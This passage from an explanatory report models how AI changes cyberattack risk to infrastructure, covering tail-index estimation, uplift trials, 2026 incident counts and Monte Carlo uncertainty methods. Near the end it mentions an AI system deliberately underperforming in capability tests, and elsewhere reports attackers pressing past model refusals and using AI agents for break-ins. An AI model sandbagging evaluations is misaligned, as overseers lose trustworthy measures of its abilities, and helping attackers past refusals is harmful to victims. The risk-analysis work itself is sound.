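The record also leaves out near misses, in this case because they cause little or no loss. When the hackers in the Polish case tried to run data-destroying software at the large heating plant, the plant's security software blocked them. The country was in the middle of snowstorms and low temperatures, so a long heating failure could have been very harmful, but the attack appears in a table of losses as a small number or not at all. An analyst can estimate what would have happened with slightly worse luck, as Halstead and Righetti did when they estimated what WannaCry would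 have cost without its kill switch.

Suppose attackers reached the invented region's industrial controls 30 times in 20 years, and experts think each intrusion had a one-in-ten chance of doing $100 million of damage. That implies three such events, or 0.15 a year, a little below the rate from the recorded losses. A count of 30 is statistically much steadier than a count of four. But the one-in-ten chance is a judgement, and if it is off by a factor of two, the estimated rate will be too. Near misses can still reveal a change in the risk before any large loss does.

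### How heavy is the tail?

A tail index is even harder to estimate than a rate. Suppose the four attacks did $120 million, $150 million, $250 million and $620 million of damage. The standard method, the Hill estimator, divides the number of losses by the sum of their logarithms, after dividing each loss by the threshold:

α = 4 / (ln 1.2 + ln 1.5 + ln 2.5 + ln 6.2) = 4 / 3.33 = 1.2

With only four losses, the 90% interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.3. The four losses average $285 million, less than half the model's mean of $600 million. A gap like this is normal for such a heavy tail because, as with the worms, a short record usually misses the largest losses.

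Analysts therefore borrow evidence from larger sets of losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects several estimates. Studies by Eling and Wirfs in 2019 and Eling and Schnell in 2020 put the index for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. Moscadelli, in a 2004 study of banks' losses from errors, fraud and failed systems, found values between 0.7 and 1.2 in eight lines of business. Six of the eight were below 1, though only two were significantly so. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) applied the Hill estimator to financial losses from cyber events between 2008 and 2020, and found values mostly below 1 across business sectors and types of risk. (Some researchers use "tail index" for 1/α, so that a higher number means a heavier tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) is one example.)

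An index of 1 or less means the distribution has no finite mean. The average of the recorded losses never settles, because a new loss will eventually be large enough to raise it again. At an index of 0.65, a record with ten times as many losses would typically have an average more than three times as high. An insurer could not base a price on such an average, and *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* concludes that tails this heavy could make cyber risk uninsurable.

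However, no real region can lose an infinite amount of money. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure that a real dataset came from an infinite-mean model, even when that model fits best. Modellers often cut the distribution off at some maximum loss, or use a thinner tail for losses far beyond those in the data. The table shows how the index affects the running example if no event can cost more than $100 billion.

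| Tail index | $1 billion or more, per year | $10 billion or more, per year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.050 | 0.011 | $680 million |
| 1.2 | 0.014 | 0.0009 | $107 million |
| 2.3 | 0.0011 | 0.000006 | $40 million |

All three curves start at 0.225 events a year at $100 million, and all three are compatible with the four invented losses. At $10 billion, the top curve gives one event in about 90 years and the bottom curve gives one in 177,000 years.

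The example's tail index of 1.2 lies between the values suggested by two kinds of evidence. The studies of cyber losses suggest a heavier tail, but they cover many kinds of incident, and their pattern may not hold for infrastructure attacks above $100 million. The insurance models that Guy Carpenter compared suggest thinner tails. Between the 1-in-50-year and 1-in-200-year losses, the slopes of their curves correspond to indices of about 1.3 for Moody's, 1.5 for Cyence and 2.3 for CyberCube. But those are insured losses, and policy limits reduce the largest ones. An index of 1.2 is also convenient because it gives a finite mean, and that convenience is a reason to be suspicious of the choice.

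A fitted tail is least reliable for the largest losses, which matter most. The largest loss in the invented record is $620 million, so the curve's value at $10 billion extends the line to damage 16 times greater than any in the data. This assumes that whatever makes some attacks cost three times as much as others also operates at that scale, which it may not. The curve would fall faster if repair crews could restore most of the system within days, and more slowly if a long blackout stopped the water pumps and fuel deliveries that the crews need.

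The expected annual loss depends heavily on this extension. Without a cap, events of $10 billion or more account for 40% of the example's $135 million. Events of $1 trillion or more account for 16%, although few regions could lose that much. If the index is 0.65, the expected annual loss depends mainly on the cap, rising from $280 million with a $10 billion cap to $1.6 billion with a $1 trillion cap. The frequency at $1 billion doesn't depend on the cap, so it is a safer number to take from the curve.

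### Baseline data without AI

Murray and colleagues define their baseline as a world in which AI could not solve even the easiest task in their benchmarks. Most of their statistics cover the last few years before attackers widely adopted AI. To support using those years as the baseline, they note that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. This is evidence that AI's help was small, but not that there was none, since GPT-4o could solve some of the easy tasks.

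For 2026 the assumption is clearly false. In August, American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens industrial controllers. The agencies saw this mainly as preparation for later sabotage (Greig 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). AI saves hackers time, since they once had to buy a controller or study its manuals before they could attack it. Experts told Sabin that it had not fundamentally changed how hackers break in.

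An analyst can't simply remove the attacks that used AI, because incident records rarely show which ones did. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software flaws do not record AI's role in an attack even when other sources confirm it. But if the analyst keeps recent attacks in the baseline and then multiplies the rate by an uplift factor, part of AI's effect is counted twice. For example, if the invented region suffers two more attacks above the threshold between 2024 and 2026, making six in 23 years, the mean rate rises to 6.5/23 = 0.28 before the analyst applies the uplift factor.

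The correction is easy to write down. If AI has multiplied the rate of attacks by u since 2024, the three recent years should produce as many attacks as 3u years without AI, so the baseline rate is

6.5 / (20 + 3u)

This is 0.25 if u is 2 and 0.20 if u is 4, but the analyst needed the baseline to measure u, the uplift.

Stopping the record at 2023 avoids this circle, but the baseline then gets older each year, and other things change besides AI. The American advisory on Iranian hackers attributes the recent escalation of their attacks to hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel. Even without AI, there would probably have been more attacks in 2026 than in 2023, so comparing the two years would overstate AI's effect.

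Jackson and colleagues expect that experiments with volunteers may eventually be the only way to measure uplift. Such experiments could show how much AI improves the chance of breaking into a water plant's controls, but not how many attacks a hostile government would have ordered if its hackers had no AI. Researchers would still have to estimate the number of attacks in the baseline from old records and expert judgement.

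## Does AI mean more attacks or more damaging ones?

AI can change the baseline curve by making harmful attacks more frequent, more severe, or both. More attackers, more attempts by each attacker and a better chance of success all raise frequency. Severity rises when attackers reach larger targets, an attack spreads further before anyone stops it, or victims take longer to recover.

Some changes clearly affect only frequency. The language used to make Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers, but News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* reports that AI has removed that barrier. Japan therefore has more attackers, but their attacks aren't necessarily more damaging. Other changes could increase either frequency or damage. A team that breaks in twice as fast can attack twice as many utilities, or use the time saved to get deeper into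 one.

AI companies' safety policies focus on help for unskilled attackers. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that these policies generally set no thresholds for help to highly skilled attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. The paper does not settle how to distinguish help whose effects add up across many novices from help that lets one group carry out a large-scale attack.

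### Three changes to one curve

In the running example, attacks that do at least $100 million of damage occur 0.225 times a year, and the tail index is 1.2. The table shows what happens if AI triples the rate, triples every loss, or lowers the tail index to 0.9.

| Change | $100 million or more, per year | $1 billion or more, per year | $10 billion or more, per year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
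| None (baseline) | 0.225 | 0.014 | 0.0009 | $135 million |
| Rate tripled | 0.675 | 0.043 | 0.0027 | $405 million |
| Every loss tripled | 0.225 | 0.053 | 0.0033 | $405 million |
| Tail index of 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.028 | 0.0036 | infinite |

Tripling the attack rate triples the frequency at every loss level. Tripling every loss instead gives the same expected annual loss but a higher frequency of attacks costing at least $1 billion. This is because attacks costing between $100 million and $300 million contribute about $80 million of the yearly average when the rate is tripled. When losses are tripled, every attack counted in the table costs at least $300 million, so the same average comes from larger attacks.

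Lowering the tail index has the same effect as multiplying each loss by a factor that grows with its size. A $200 million attack becomes a $250 million one, and a $10 billion attack becomes a $46 billion one. This could happen if AI mainly helped attacks that already spread widely to spread further. The frequency of losses above $1 billion only doubles, the smallest increase of the three, while the frequency of losses above $10 billion quadruples, the largest. A regulator who looked only at the $1 billion threshold in California's law would miss the larger increase at $10 billion.

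The expected annual loss is no better a guide. An index of 0.9 makes it infinite unless the analyst caps the losses. With a cap of $100 billion per event, it is $246 million with the lower index, $299 million with tripled losses and $320 million with the tripled rate. With a cap of $1 trillion, the lower index gives the highest figure of the three, $363 million.

### Why loss records may not separate them

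Suppose the power law also holds for attacks that cost less than $100 million. If AI multiplies every loss by m, an attack now does damage of x or more if it would once have done x/m or more. The new exceedance frequency is therefore

0.225 × (x / (m × $100 million))^(−1.2) = m^1.2 × 0.225 × (x / $100 million)^(−1.2)

This is the old curve multiplied by m^1.2. When m is 3, the multiplier is about 3.7, so tripling every loss produces the same curve as making attacks about 3.7 times as frequent.

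The table's row for tripled losses doesn't show this because it counts only attacks that were already over the threshold. Attacks that used to cost between $33 million and $100 million would now exceed it too. They would add about 0.62 events a year, raising the recorded rate from 0.225 to 0.84 and the expected annual loss to about $505 million.

The average recorded loss doesn't help either, because it stays at $600 million even though every attack has become three times as costly. The newly recorded attacks are small enough to pull the average back down. An analyst who sees the number of recorded attacks triple therefore can't tell whether attacks have become three times as frequent or 2.5 times as costly.

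A power law can't hold for losses all the way down to zero, since that would imply infinitely many tiny attacks. The real curve must bend somewhere, and the position of the bend can help show whether AI makes attacks more frequent or more damaging. If the most common loss is $5 million and AI triples every loss, the most common loss rises to $15 million. If AI only adds more attacks of the same kind, the most common loss stays at $5 million. To see the difference, an analyst needs good records of small attacks, which victims often don't report.

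Another approach is to count intrusions regardless of how much damage they do. In the invented region, attackers reached industrial controls 30 times in 20 years, or 1.5 times a year. If AI triples the number of attacks, there should be about nine such intrusions in two years. If it triples the damage per attack instead, there should be about three. The chance of seeing seven or more is 79% in the first case and 3% in the second, so two years would probably be enough to tell which is happening. Attacks above $100 million are too rare to use this way. In five years there would be about one at the old rate and three or four at the tripled rate, and chance could easily account for the difference. The main weakness of counting intrusions is that better detection also raises the count.

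Severity has to be measured separately from the number of attacks, for example by how many customers lose power, how many computers an intruder reaches and how long repairs take. Comparing similar victims before and after attackers had AI would keep a change in targets from being mistaken for a change in damage. Records of failed attempts would show whether attackers are trying more often or succeeding more often.

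### What a randomised trial found

Experiments can measure some of the ways AI could make attacks more frequent. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted hacking challenges, including three attacks they had to carry out from start to finish. Half of them could use AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

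Overall, AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the three attacks. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who completed an attack were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either.

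A trial of this size could easily miss a large effect. Suppose 48% of 40 novices with AI completed an attack, compared with 30% of 40 novices without it. The difference is 18 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +39, which includes zero. A risk model also needs a multiplier, not a difference in percentage points. An 18-point rise nearly triples the number of successes if the starting rate is 10%, but adds less than a third if the starting rate is 60%.

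AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work at every step. Outside the laboratory, this might increase the number of attackers more than the success rate of existing ones. Safeguards hindered some participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. SaferAI's estimates assume that safeguards don't hinder attackers.

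The trial was out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour using models available in April 2026. The total cost was less than $20, and the instructions were simple and contained no real hacking knowledge. The human participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. An uplift multiplier hardly makes sense for those challenges because the success rate without an agent was close to zero.

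However, none of the challenges had a defender who could notice the attack and respond. The challenges also can't show how many people would commit a crime if it became this easy, or how much damage those people would do.

### Who gains most?

The shape of the curve depends partly on whom AI helps most. Help for novices should mostly add small attacks, while help for skilled teams could bring larger and better-defended targets within reach. The RAND trial is tentative evidence that novices gain more, but a hacking contest had the opposite result. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 1,078 teams in a three-day competition, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained considerably from AI, and less skilled teams did worse. This was not a randomised trial, and teams that adopt AI agents early may be unusual in other ways.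 The two studies also tested different uses of AI, since the RAND participants who had AI asked a chatbot for advice rather than directing an agent.

There is some evidence that AI can now reach harder targets. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no planted flaw for them to find. In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December 2026. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned and found attackers using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations, which affect how far an intruder gets and so how much damage an attack can do. But Anthropic selected cases with enough detail to assess, and these may be more advanced than most.

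### The autumn of 2026

The attacks that the NCSC has seen since September suggest that attacks are becoming more frequent. Many of them used "agentic offensive frameworks", software for security testing that lets an AI model carry out much of a break-in by itself. Martin reports that the agency thinks the tools in these frameworks give a typical attacker no new capability. But they work quickly, search exhaustively, learn from failure and cost little. They also make a lot of noise on a network, so defenders can detect them easily, at least until someone builds a stealthier version.

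In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) gives an example from the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. The attacks reported to the NCSC had effects ranging from outages to intruders gaining control of systems, so easy and familiar methods can still do serious damage.

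Commercial figures give a rough idea of the increase. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and incident response firms. Most reported a sharp rise in breaches in October, and many put it between 30% and 100%. Incidents at Kroll, LevelBlue and Booz Allen Hamilton were up 72%, 60% and 27% on the previous October. Sygnia reported three times as many attacks, while Sophos and Huntress reported no change.

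These firms profit from concern about cyberattacks, and their customer numbers change from year to year. Some also counted requests for help rather than confirmed incidents. A victim that one firm turns away will call another, so a single attack can appear in several firms' figures.

The firm Rapid7 had 41% more incidents than a year earlier, but the number of severe ones stayed level. This pattern fits a fourth possibility, in which AI adds mainly small attacks, better than the three changes in the table, which all make large losses more frequent. Suppose that in the running example AI adds 0.45 attacks a year with a tail index of 2.3. The frequency at $100 million triples, from 0.225 to 0.675 a year, but the frequency at $1 billion rises only from 0.014 to 0.016. An analyst who multiplied the whole curve by three would greatly overstate the increase in severe attacks.

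More frequent attacks can also make each one worse. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year. A company that can't find help may stay offline longer and lose more money. If the rate of attacks doubles and the resulting delays raise every loss by 20%, losses above $1 billion become about 2.5 times as frequent (2 × 1.2^1.2). Criminals can get overstretched too. When one of Sygnia's would-be clients tried to pay a ransom, the gang said it was too busy and asked the client to wait, apparently because AI had sped up the hacking more than the extortion.

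Japan's official count shows a steeper rise. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that companies notified the privacy regulator of 830 breaches in the first 16 days of October. They reported fewer than 200 a month from April to June, so the daily rate rose about eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so some of October's reports may concern earlier attacks.

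The regulator also published a breakdown by size, which is rare for such recent data. In 588 of the 830 breaches, the number of people whose data leaked was below 100,000. At the top end, four breaches each hit more than 10 million people, and another 18 hit from 1 million to 10 million. That means 22 breaches affected at least a million people, 5.5 times as many as affected over 10 million. This ratio corresponds to a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of people affected, although four breaches are too few for a reliable estimate. An analyst would need the same breakdown for the spring to see whether breaches had become larger as well as more common.

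The count also depends on what the regulator treats as an event. An attack on one cloud provider can expose the data of many companies, each of which then files a report. The running example counts campaigns, so those reports would be a single event with high severity. Part of the eightfold rise in frequency could therefore come from each attack affecting more companies.

### Flaws found and flaws used

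Software flaws are easier to count than attacks because researchers publish them. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). Because the total had more than doubled since 2025, a steady 1.4% means that the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled, to about 1,400.

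Other counts show a smaller increase. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Talos, a Cisco research unit: published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the American government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%. Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them. But *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. The sources may use different periods and standards of proof. Attackers have also had less time to exploit recently published flaws, so early figures tend to be low.

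*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping attackers exploit them. That may have changed by the autumn. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor substitute for the number of attacks, since attackers can use one flaw against a single company or against thousands. The attacks the NCSC describes used already well-known weaknesses, so they would hardly affect a count of new flaws.

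### The Binance theft

The largest loss of the autumn came on 29 October, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Satter mentions the theft in an account of breaches that people in the industry attribute to AI tools. The FBI blamed North Korea, which was already stealing cryptocurrency before it had capable AI. Binance's investigation found that the hackers had prepared for months, in part by using sham job interviews, and had hijacked an AI tool.

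AI's part in the theft is disputed. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was Binance's own AI tool (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, November 2026). On this view, the other steps needed no AI, and Binance was exposed because it had adopted AI. A model that estimates only how much AI improves attackers' skills would leave out this source of higher losses.

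The record is so short that adding one $6.3 billion attack to the four losses in the running example would lower the Hill estimate of the tail index from 1.2 to 0.67. But such a loss could occur by chance without any change in the tail. With an index of 1.2, about 0.7% of attacks above the threshold do at least $6.3 billion of damage, compared with 2.4% when the index is 0.9. One such loss is some evidence for the heavier tail, but it can't show that AI is the cause. Binance is also a poor guide to infrastructure losses, because thieves can take billions from an exchange in one operation, while a blackout does its damage over hours or days.

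### When AI helps defenders

Defenders use AI too, so the multiplier can be less than one if it includes their gains. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft AI agent that helps security analysts sort through suspicious emails reported by users. Analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as those without it, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. However, Microsoft was testing its own product, and the trial did not measure how many break-ins the analysts prevented.

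Small improvements in defence can compound because an attack has to get through many steps. In SaferAI's ransomware model, nine steps must all succeed. If defenders cut the chance of success at each step by a tenth, the overall chance falls to 0.9⁹, or 39% of what it was. Even if attackers made twice as many attempts, successful attacks would fall by 23%. Small improvements by attackers compound too. Raising the chance of success at each step by a tenth would multiply successful attacks by 2.4 for the same number of attempts.

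AI could also reduce severity by helping defenders notice intruders sooner and restore systems faster. If AI halved every loss while attackers tripled the rate of attacks, the frequency of losses above $1 billion would rise by a factor of 3 × 0.5^1.2, or only about 1.3.

Official bodies expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term, as the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports one explanation from Dave Chismon of the NCSC. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but there is often no such signal when a defence works. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad fix can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each change. Johnson reports that American policymakers were already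 looking into outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to fix flaws found by AI. A record of attacks would leave out the losses from these outages.

The balance may shift later. Talos expects the surge in newly found flaws to level off once AI has finished checking old code. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the undergrowth that feeds such fires.

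That benefit will go first to organisations that can install fixes quickly. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC expected AI to increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes by 2027. A software company that updates its servers within hours might face fewer successful attacks than before AI. A water utility that can't stop its pumps to update an old controller could face many more. General cybercrime figures may therefore understate the uplift for infrastructure.

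## How does uncertain uplift become a family of curves?

The attack counts from the autumn of 2026 show anything from no change to an eightfold rise, and few of them distinguish a rise in the number of attacks from a rise in their severity. Using a single multiplier for AI's effect would mean ignoring most of that range, so an analyst can instead give each plausible multiplier a probability, work out the resulting risk curve, and keep all the curves.

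### Two nested loops

When several quantities are unknown, a computer can do this by Monte Carlo sampling with one loop inside another. The outer loop handles epistemic uncertainty:

1. Draw a baseline rate, an uplift and a tail index from the distributions that express the analyst's beliefs about them.
2. Hold those three values fixed and find the risk curve they imply. This is the inner loop.
3. Store the curve and return to step 1.

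In the running example, the baseline rate would come from the gamma distribution fitted to the region's four recorded attacks. A formula then gives the whole curve at once:

exceedance frequency = baseline rate × uplift × (x / $100 million)^(−tail index)

A more realistic model may have no such formula, for instance if an attack does more damage when repair crews are still busy with the previous one. The inner loop then keeps the three values fixed, so all the randomness in it is aleatory. It simulates perhaps 10,000 years, as an insurer's catastrophe model does, and counts how often damage exceeds each level.

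After 1,000 rounds of the outer loop, the analyst has 1,000 equally probable curves. To find the 90% reading at $1 billion, the analyst sorts their heights at that point from lowest to highest and takes the 900th. The inner loop has to cover enough years to keep random noise small. On the baseline curve, 10,000 years contain about nine attacks of $10 billion or more, give or take three. Two rounds with identical outer-loop draws could therefore produce visibly different curves, and the analyst would mistake that noise for ignorance about the rate.

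Merging the loops, so that each simulated year gets a fresh rate, uplift and tail index, saves time but produces only the average of the family of curves, without showing how much the curves differ. It also treats the unknown uplift as if it changed at random every year, tenfold in one and absent in the next, although the actual uplift will probably be similar from one year to the next.

Each published model covered so far has only one of the two loops, the inner one in insurers' catastrophe models and the outer one in SaferAI's. Murray and colleagues list a two-level version among possible extensions but left it out to keep their first models simple.

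### Six curves

An analyst can calculate a small family of curves by hand. In this example, the baseline rate stays at 0.225 attacks a year of $100 million or more. AI multiplies that rate by 1, 3 or 10, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the tail index is either 1.2 (70%) or 0.9 (30%). These probabilities are invented, though the average uplift of 3.6 is close to what Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected for worms in their uplift scenario. If the uplift and the tail index are independent, the probability of each pair is the product of the two probabilities. A tenfold uplift with the heavier tail (0.9), for example, has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

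| Uplift | Tail index | Probability | $1 billion or more, per year | $10 billion or more, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 28% | 0.014 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 12% | 0.028 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 28% | 0.043 | 0.0027 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 12% | 0.085 | 0.0107 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 14% | 0.142 | 0.0090 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 6% | 0.283 | 0.0357 |

The frequencies in the $1 billion column are in ascending order, so the analyst can find the percentiles by adding up the probabilities from the top. The total passes 50% in the third row, so the median exceedance frequency is 0.043 a year. It passes 90% in the fifth row, so the 90th percentile is 0.142. The probability-weighted mean is 0.066. At $10 billion, the median is 0.0027, the mean 0.0061 and the 90th percentile 0.0107.

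The 90% reading lies on the curve with tenfold uplift and the lighter tail at $1 billion, but on the curve with threefold uplift and the heavier tail at $10 billion. These two curves cross at about $5.5 billion. Uncertainty about the tail matters more as damage grows, because it changes the frequency by a factor of two at $1 billion and four at $10 billion. Uncertainty about the uplift changes the frequency by a factor of up to ten at both damage levels. A tenfold uplift has only a 20% probability but accounts for 56% of the mean frequency at $1 billion.

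If the baseline rate varied too, the curves would spread further apart, but the means would stay the same because the rate's average is 0.225.

### Why the averaging comes last

If a curve puts the frequency of $1 billion attacks at f per year, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−10f), provided that attacks arrive independently and f stays constant. This chance is 13% on the lowest of the six curves and 94% on the highest. The average, weighted by the probabilities of the curves, is 39.5%. Averaging the frequencies first, and putting the resulting 0.066 into the same formula, gives 48.5%.

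The family of curves supports the lower figure. Both calculations imply an average of 0.66 attacks per decade, but they distribute those attacks differently. On the highest curve, a decade has 2.8 attacks on average, so many of them fall in decades that already have one. Averaging the rates first spreads the same attacks more evenly, so more decades contain at least one.

But the averaged rate underestimates the chance of a very bad decade. It gives a 3.0% chance of three or more $1 billion attacks in ten years, while the family gives 6.6%. An insurer that relied on the averaged rate would overestimate its chance of having to pay at all and underestimate its chance of having to pay repeatedly. Ben's joke-shop coin made runs of heads more likely for the same reason. Over a single year, the family and the averaged rate give almost the same chance of at least one attack, 6.2% and 6.4%, so the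 mistake is hard to notice in a one-year model.

### What quiet years teach

Keeping the curves separate also lets the analyst update the probability of each one as evidence arrives. Suppose three years pass without a $1 billion attack. The probability of this is 96% on the lowest curve and 43% on the highest. Using Bayes' theorem, the analyst lowers the highest curve's probability from 6% to 3% and raises the lowest curve's from 28% to 32%.

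Three quiet years lower the mean only from 0.066 to 0.055 and leave the median and 90th percentile unchanged, because most of the curves already made such a period likely. A single $1 billion attack in those three years would have raised the mean to 0.113.

Smaller attacks provide more evidence about the uplift because there are more of them. Over three years, we would expect the region to have about 0.7 attacks of $100 million or more if AI makes no difference, two if it triples the rate and almost seven if it multiplies the rate by ten. Suppose the region has two, and neither reaches $1 billion. The probability of a tenfold uplift then falls from 20% to 3%, and the mean frequency at $1 billion falls to 0.048. Surprisingly, learning of the two attacks lowers the estimated risk compared with knowing only that there was no $1 billion attack. All these updates assume that the uplift stayed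 the same for three years, which is implausible for AI.

One region's record is short, but Kaplan and Garrick describe a way to supplement such a record with data from similar cases. To estimate how often a turbine shuts down at one power plant, an analyst starts from general engineering knowledge and updates it with the records of all similar plants. This gives a distribution of how the rate varies from plant to plant, which becomes the prior for the plant in question. The analyst then updates that prior with the plant's own record. For cyberattacks, other regions could take the place of the other plants. Their records would be especially useful for estimating uplift if AI has much the same effect everywhere, because each record would then be evidence about the same number.

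### One unknown, many scenarios

The same feature causes problems when an analyst adds scenarios together. For example, attacks on power grids and attacks on water systems might each have a baseline rate of 0.1 a year and the uplift probabilities used above. If one unknown uplift applies to both, there is a 20% probability that it is ten and that the combined rate is 2 a year. If the computer draws an uplift for each scenario separately, both draws must be ten for the combined rate to reach 2 a year, and the probability of that is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

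The mean combined rate is 0.72 a year in both cases. Only the spread is wrong, but the family of curves is meant to show the spread. The error also grows as the model gets more detailed, so the analyst would appear more certain just by splitting the problem into more parts. With nine scenarios of equal size, separate draws shrink the standard deviation of the total to a third of what it should be.

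George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan warned reactor analysts about this in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). Their field now calls the effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. A plant may have several pumps of the same type, and its engineers estimate their failure rate from the same data. If that estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for all of them. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, recommends drawing the failure rate once in each round of the simulation and using it for all the pumps. In the two-loop method, this means drawing a shared uplift once per outer round and applying it to every scenario.

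Where several things must go wrong together, separate draws distort the mean as well. Guidance from the NRC warns that ignoring the correlation makes both the average risk and the uncertainty around it come out too low. Consider an attack with nine steps, like SaferAI's ransomware model. Suppose each step succeeds 60% of the time if AI turns out to be weak help and 90% if it turns out to be strong help, and that the analyst finds the two equally likely. If the same answer applies to all nine steps, the average chance of success is

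(0.6⁹ + 0.9⁹) / 2 ≈ 0.20

If the computer draws separately for each step, every step averages 75% and the result is 0.75⁹, or 0.075, which is less than 40% of the correct figure.

In the reactor models that EPRI surveyed, allowing for the correlation raised the frequency of core damage by less than 10%. But the effect grows quickly with uncertainty, and AI modellers have much worse data than reactor engineers. In EPRI's calculations for pairs of components whose failure rates are so uncertain that the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the correlation adds more than 10% to the total if joint failures of such pairs make up at least about 2% of it. SaferAI's range for annual ransomware losses is even wider than the range for those failure rates.

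Murray and colleagues capture some of this correlation by using only one expert's estimates in each round. But they don't model how attackers' chance of success affects the number of attackers, although they expect better odds to attract more people. They also point to an unknown that could affect every scenario at once. If testers fail to draw out everything an AI system can do, or the system deliberately performs badly in tests, any estimate based on its scores will be too low. They expect this possibility to matter more than any other parameter in a model that includes it.

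Sharing one uplift value across all scenarios links them too closely, since AI may help more with phishing than with sabotaging a grid. A compromise is to split the uplift into a general factor, drawn once per round, and a specific factor for each scenario. The analyst must then decide how much of the uncertainty is general. Jackson and colleagues caution that modelling each link between parameters can introduce new unknowns that defeat the purpose.

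None of this requires the attacks themselves to be connected. Grid and water attacks could happen entirely independently once the uplift is fixed, and the analyst's ignorance would still tie the two estimates together. (One flaw that sets off many attacks at once is a separate problem.)

### When experts disagree

The probabilities in the outer loop come mostly from experts, and there are several ways to combine their answers. Suppose one expert is sure that AI doesn't change the number of attacks, and another is sure that AI multiplies it by ten. With the tail index at 1.2, the method used to combine their answers changes the chance of a $1 billion attack within ten years.

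| Method | Uplift | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the two answers | 3.2 | 36% |
| Mixture, with half the probability on each answer | 1 or 10 | 45% |
| Ordinary mean of the two answers | 5.5 | 54% |

Each average produces a single curve that neither expert believes. The mixture keeps the disagreement, and Murray and colleagues use it with equal weight on each expert.

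An analyst can also update a mixture with new data. If the region has two attacks of $100 million or more in three years, the first expert's share of the probability rises from 50% to 81%. An uplift of three would fit two attacks better than either expert's answer, but neither expert gave it any probability, and Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability that starts at zero. This is a good reason to ask experts for wide ranges instead of single numbers, and for an analyst to leave some probability on values that nobody proposed.

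Experts may also disagree because they understood a question differently, so it helps to let them talk before combining their answers. Murray and colleagues held their workshop for this purpose, without requiring anyone to agree or change an answer. They used the median to summarise the group's answers for the discussion, so that one extreme answer wouldn't skew it.

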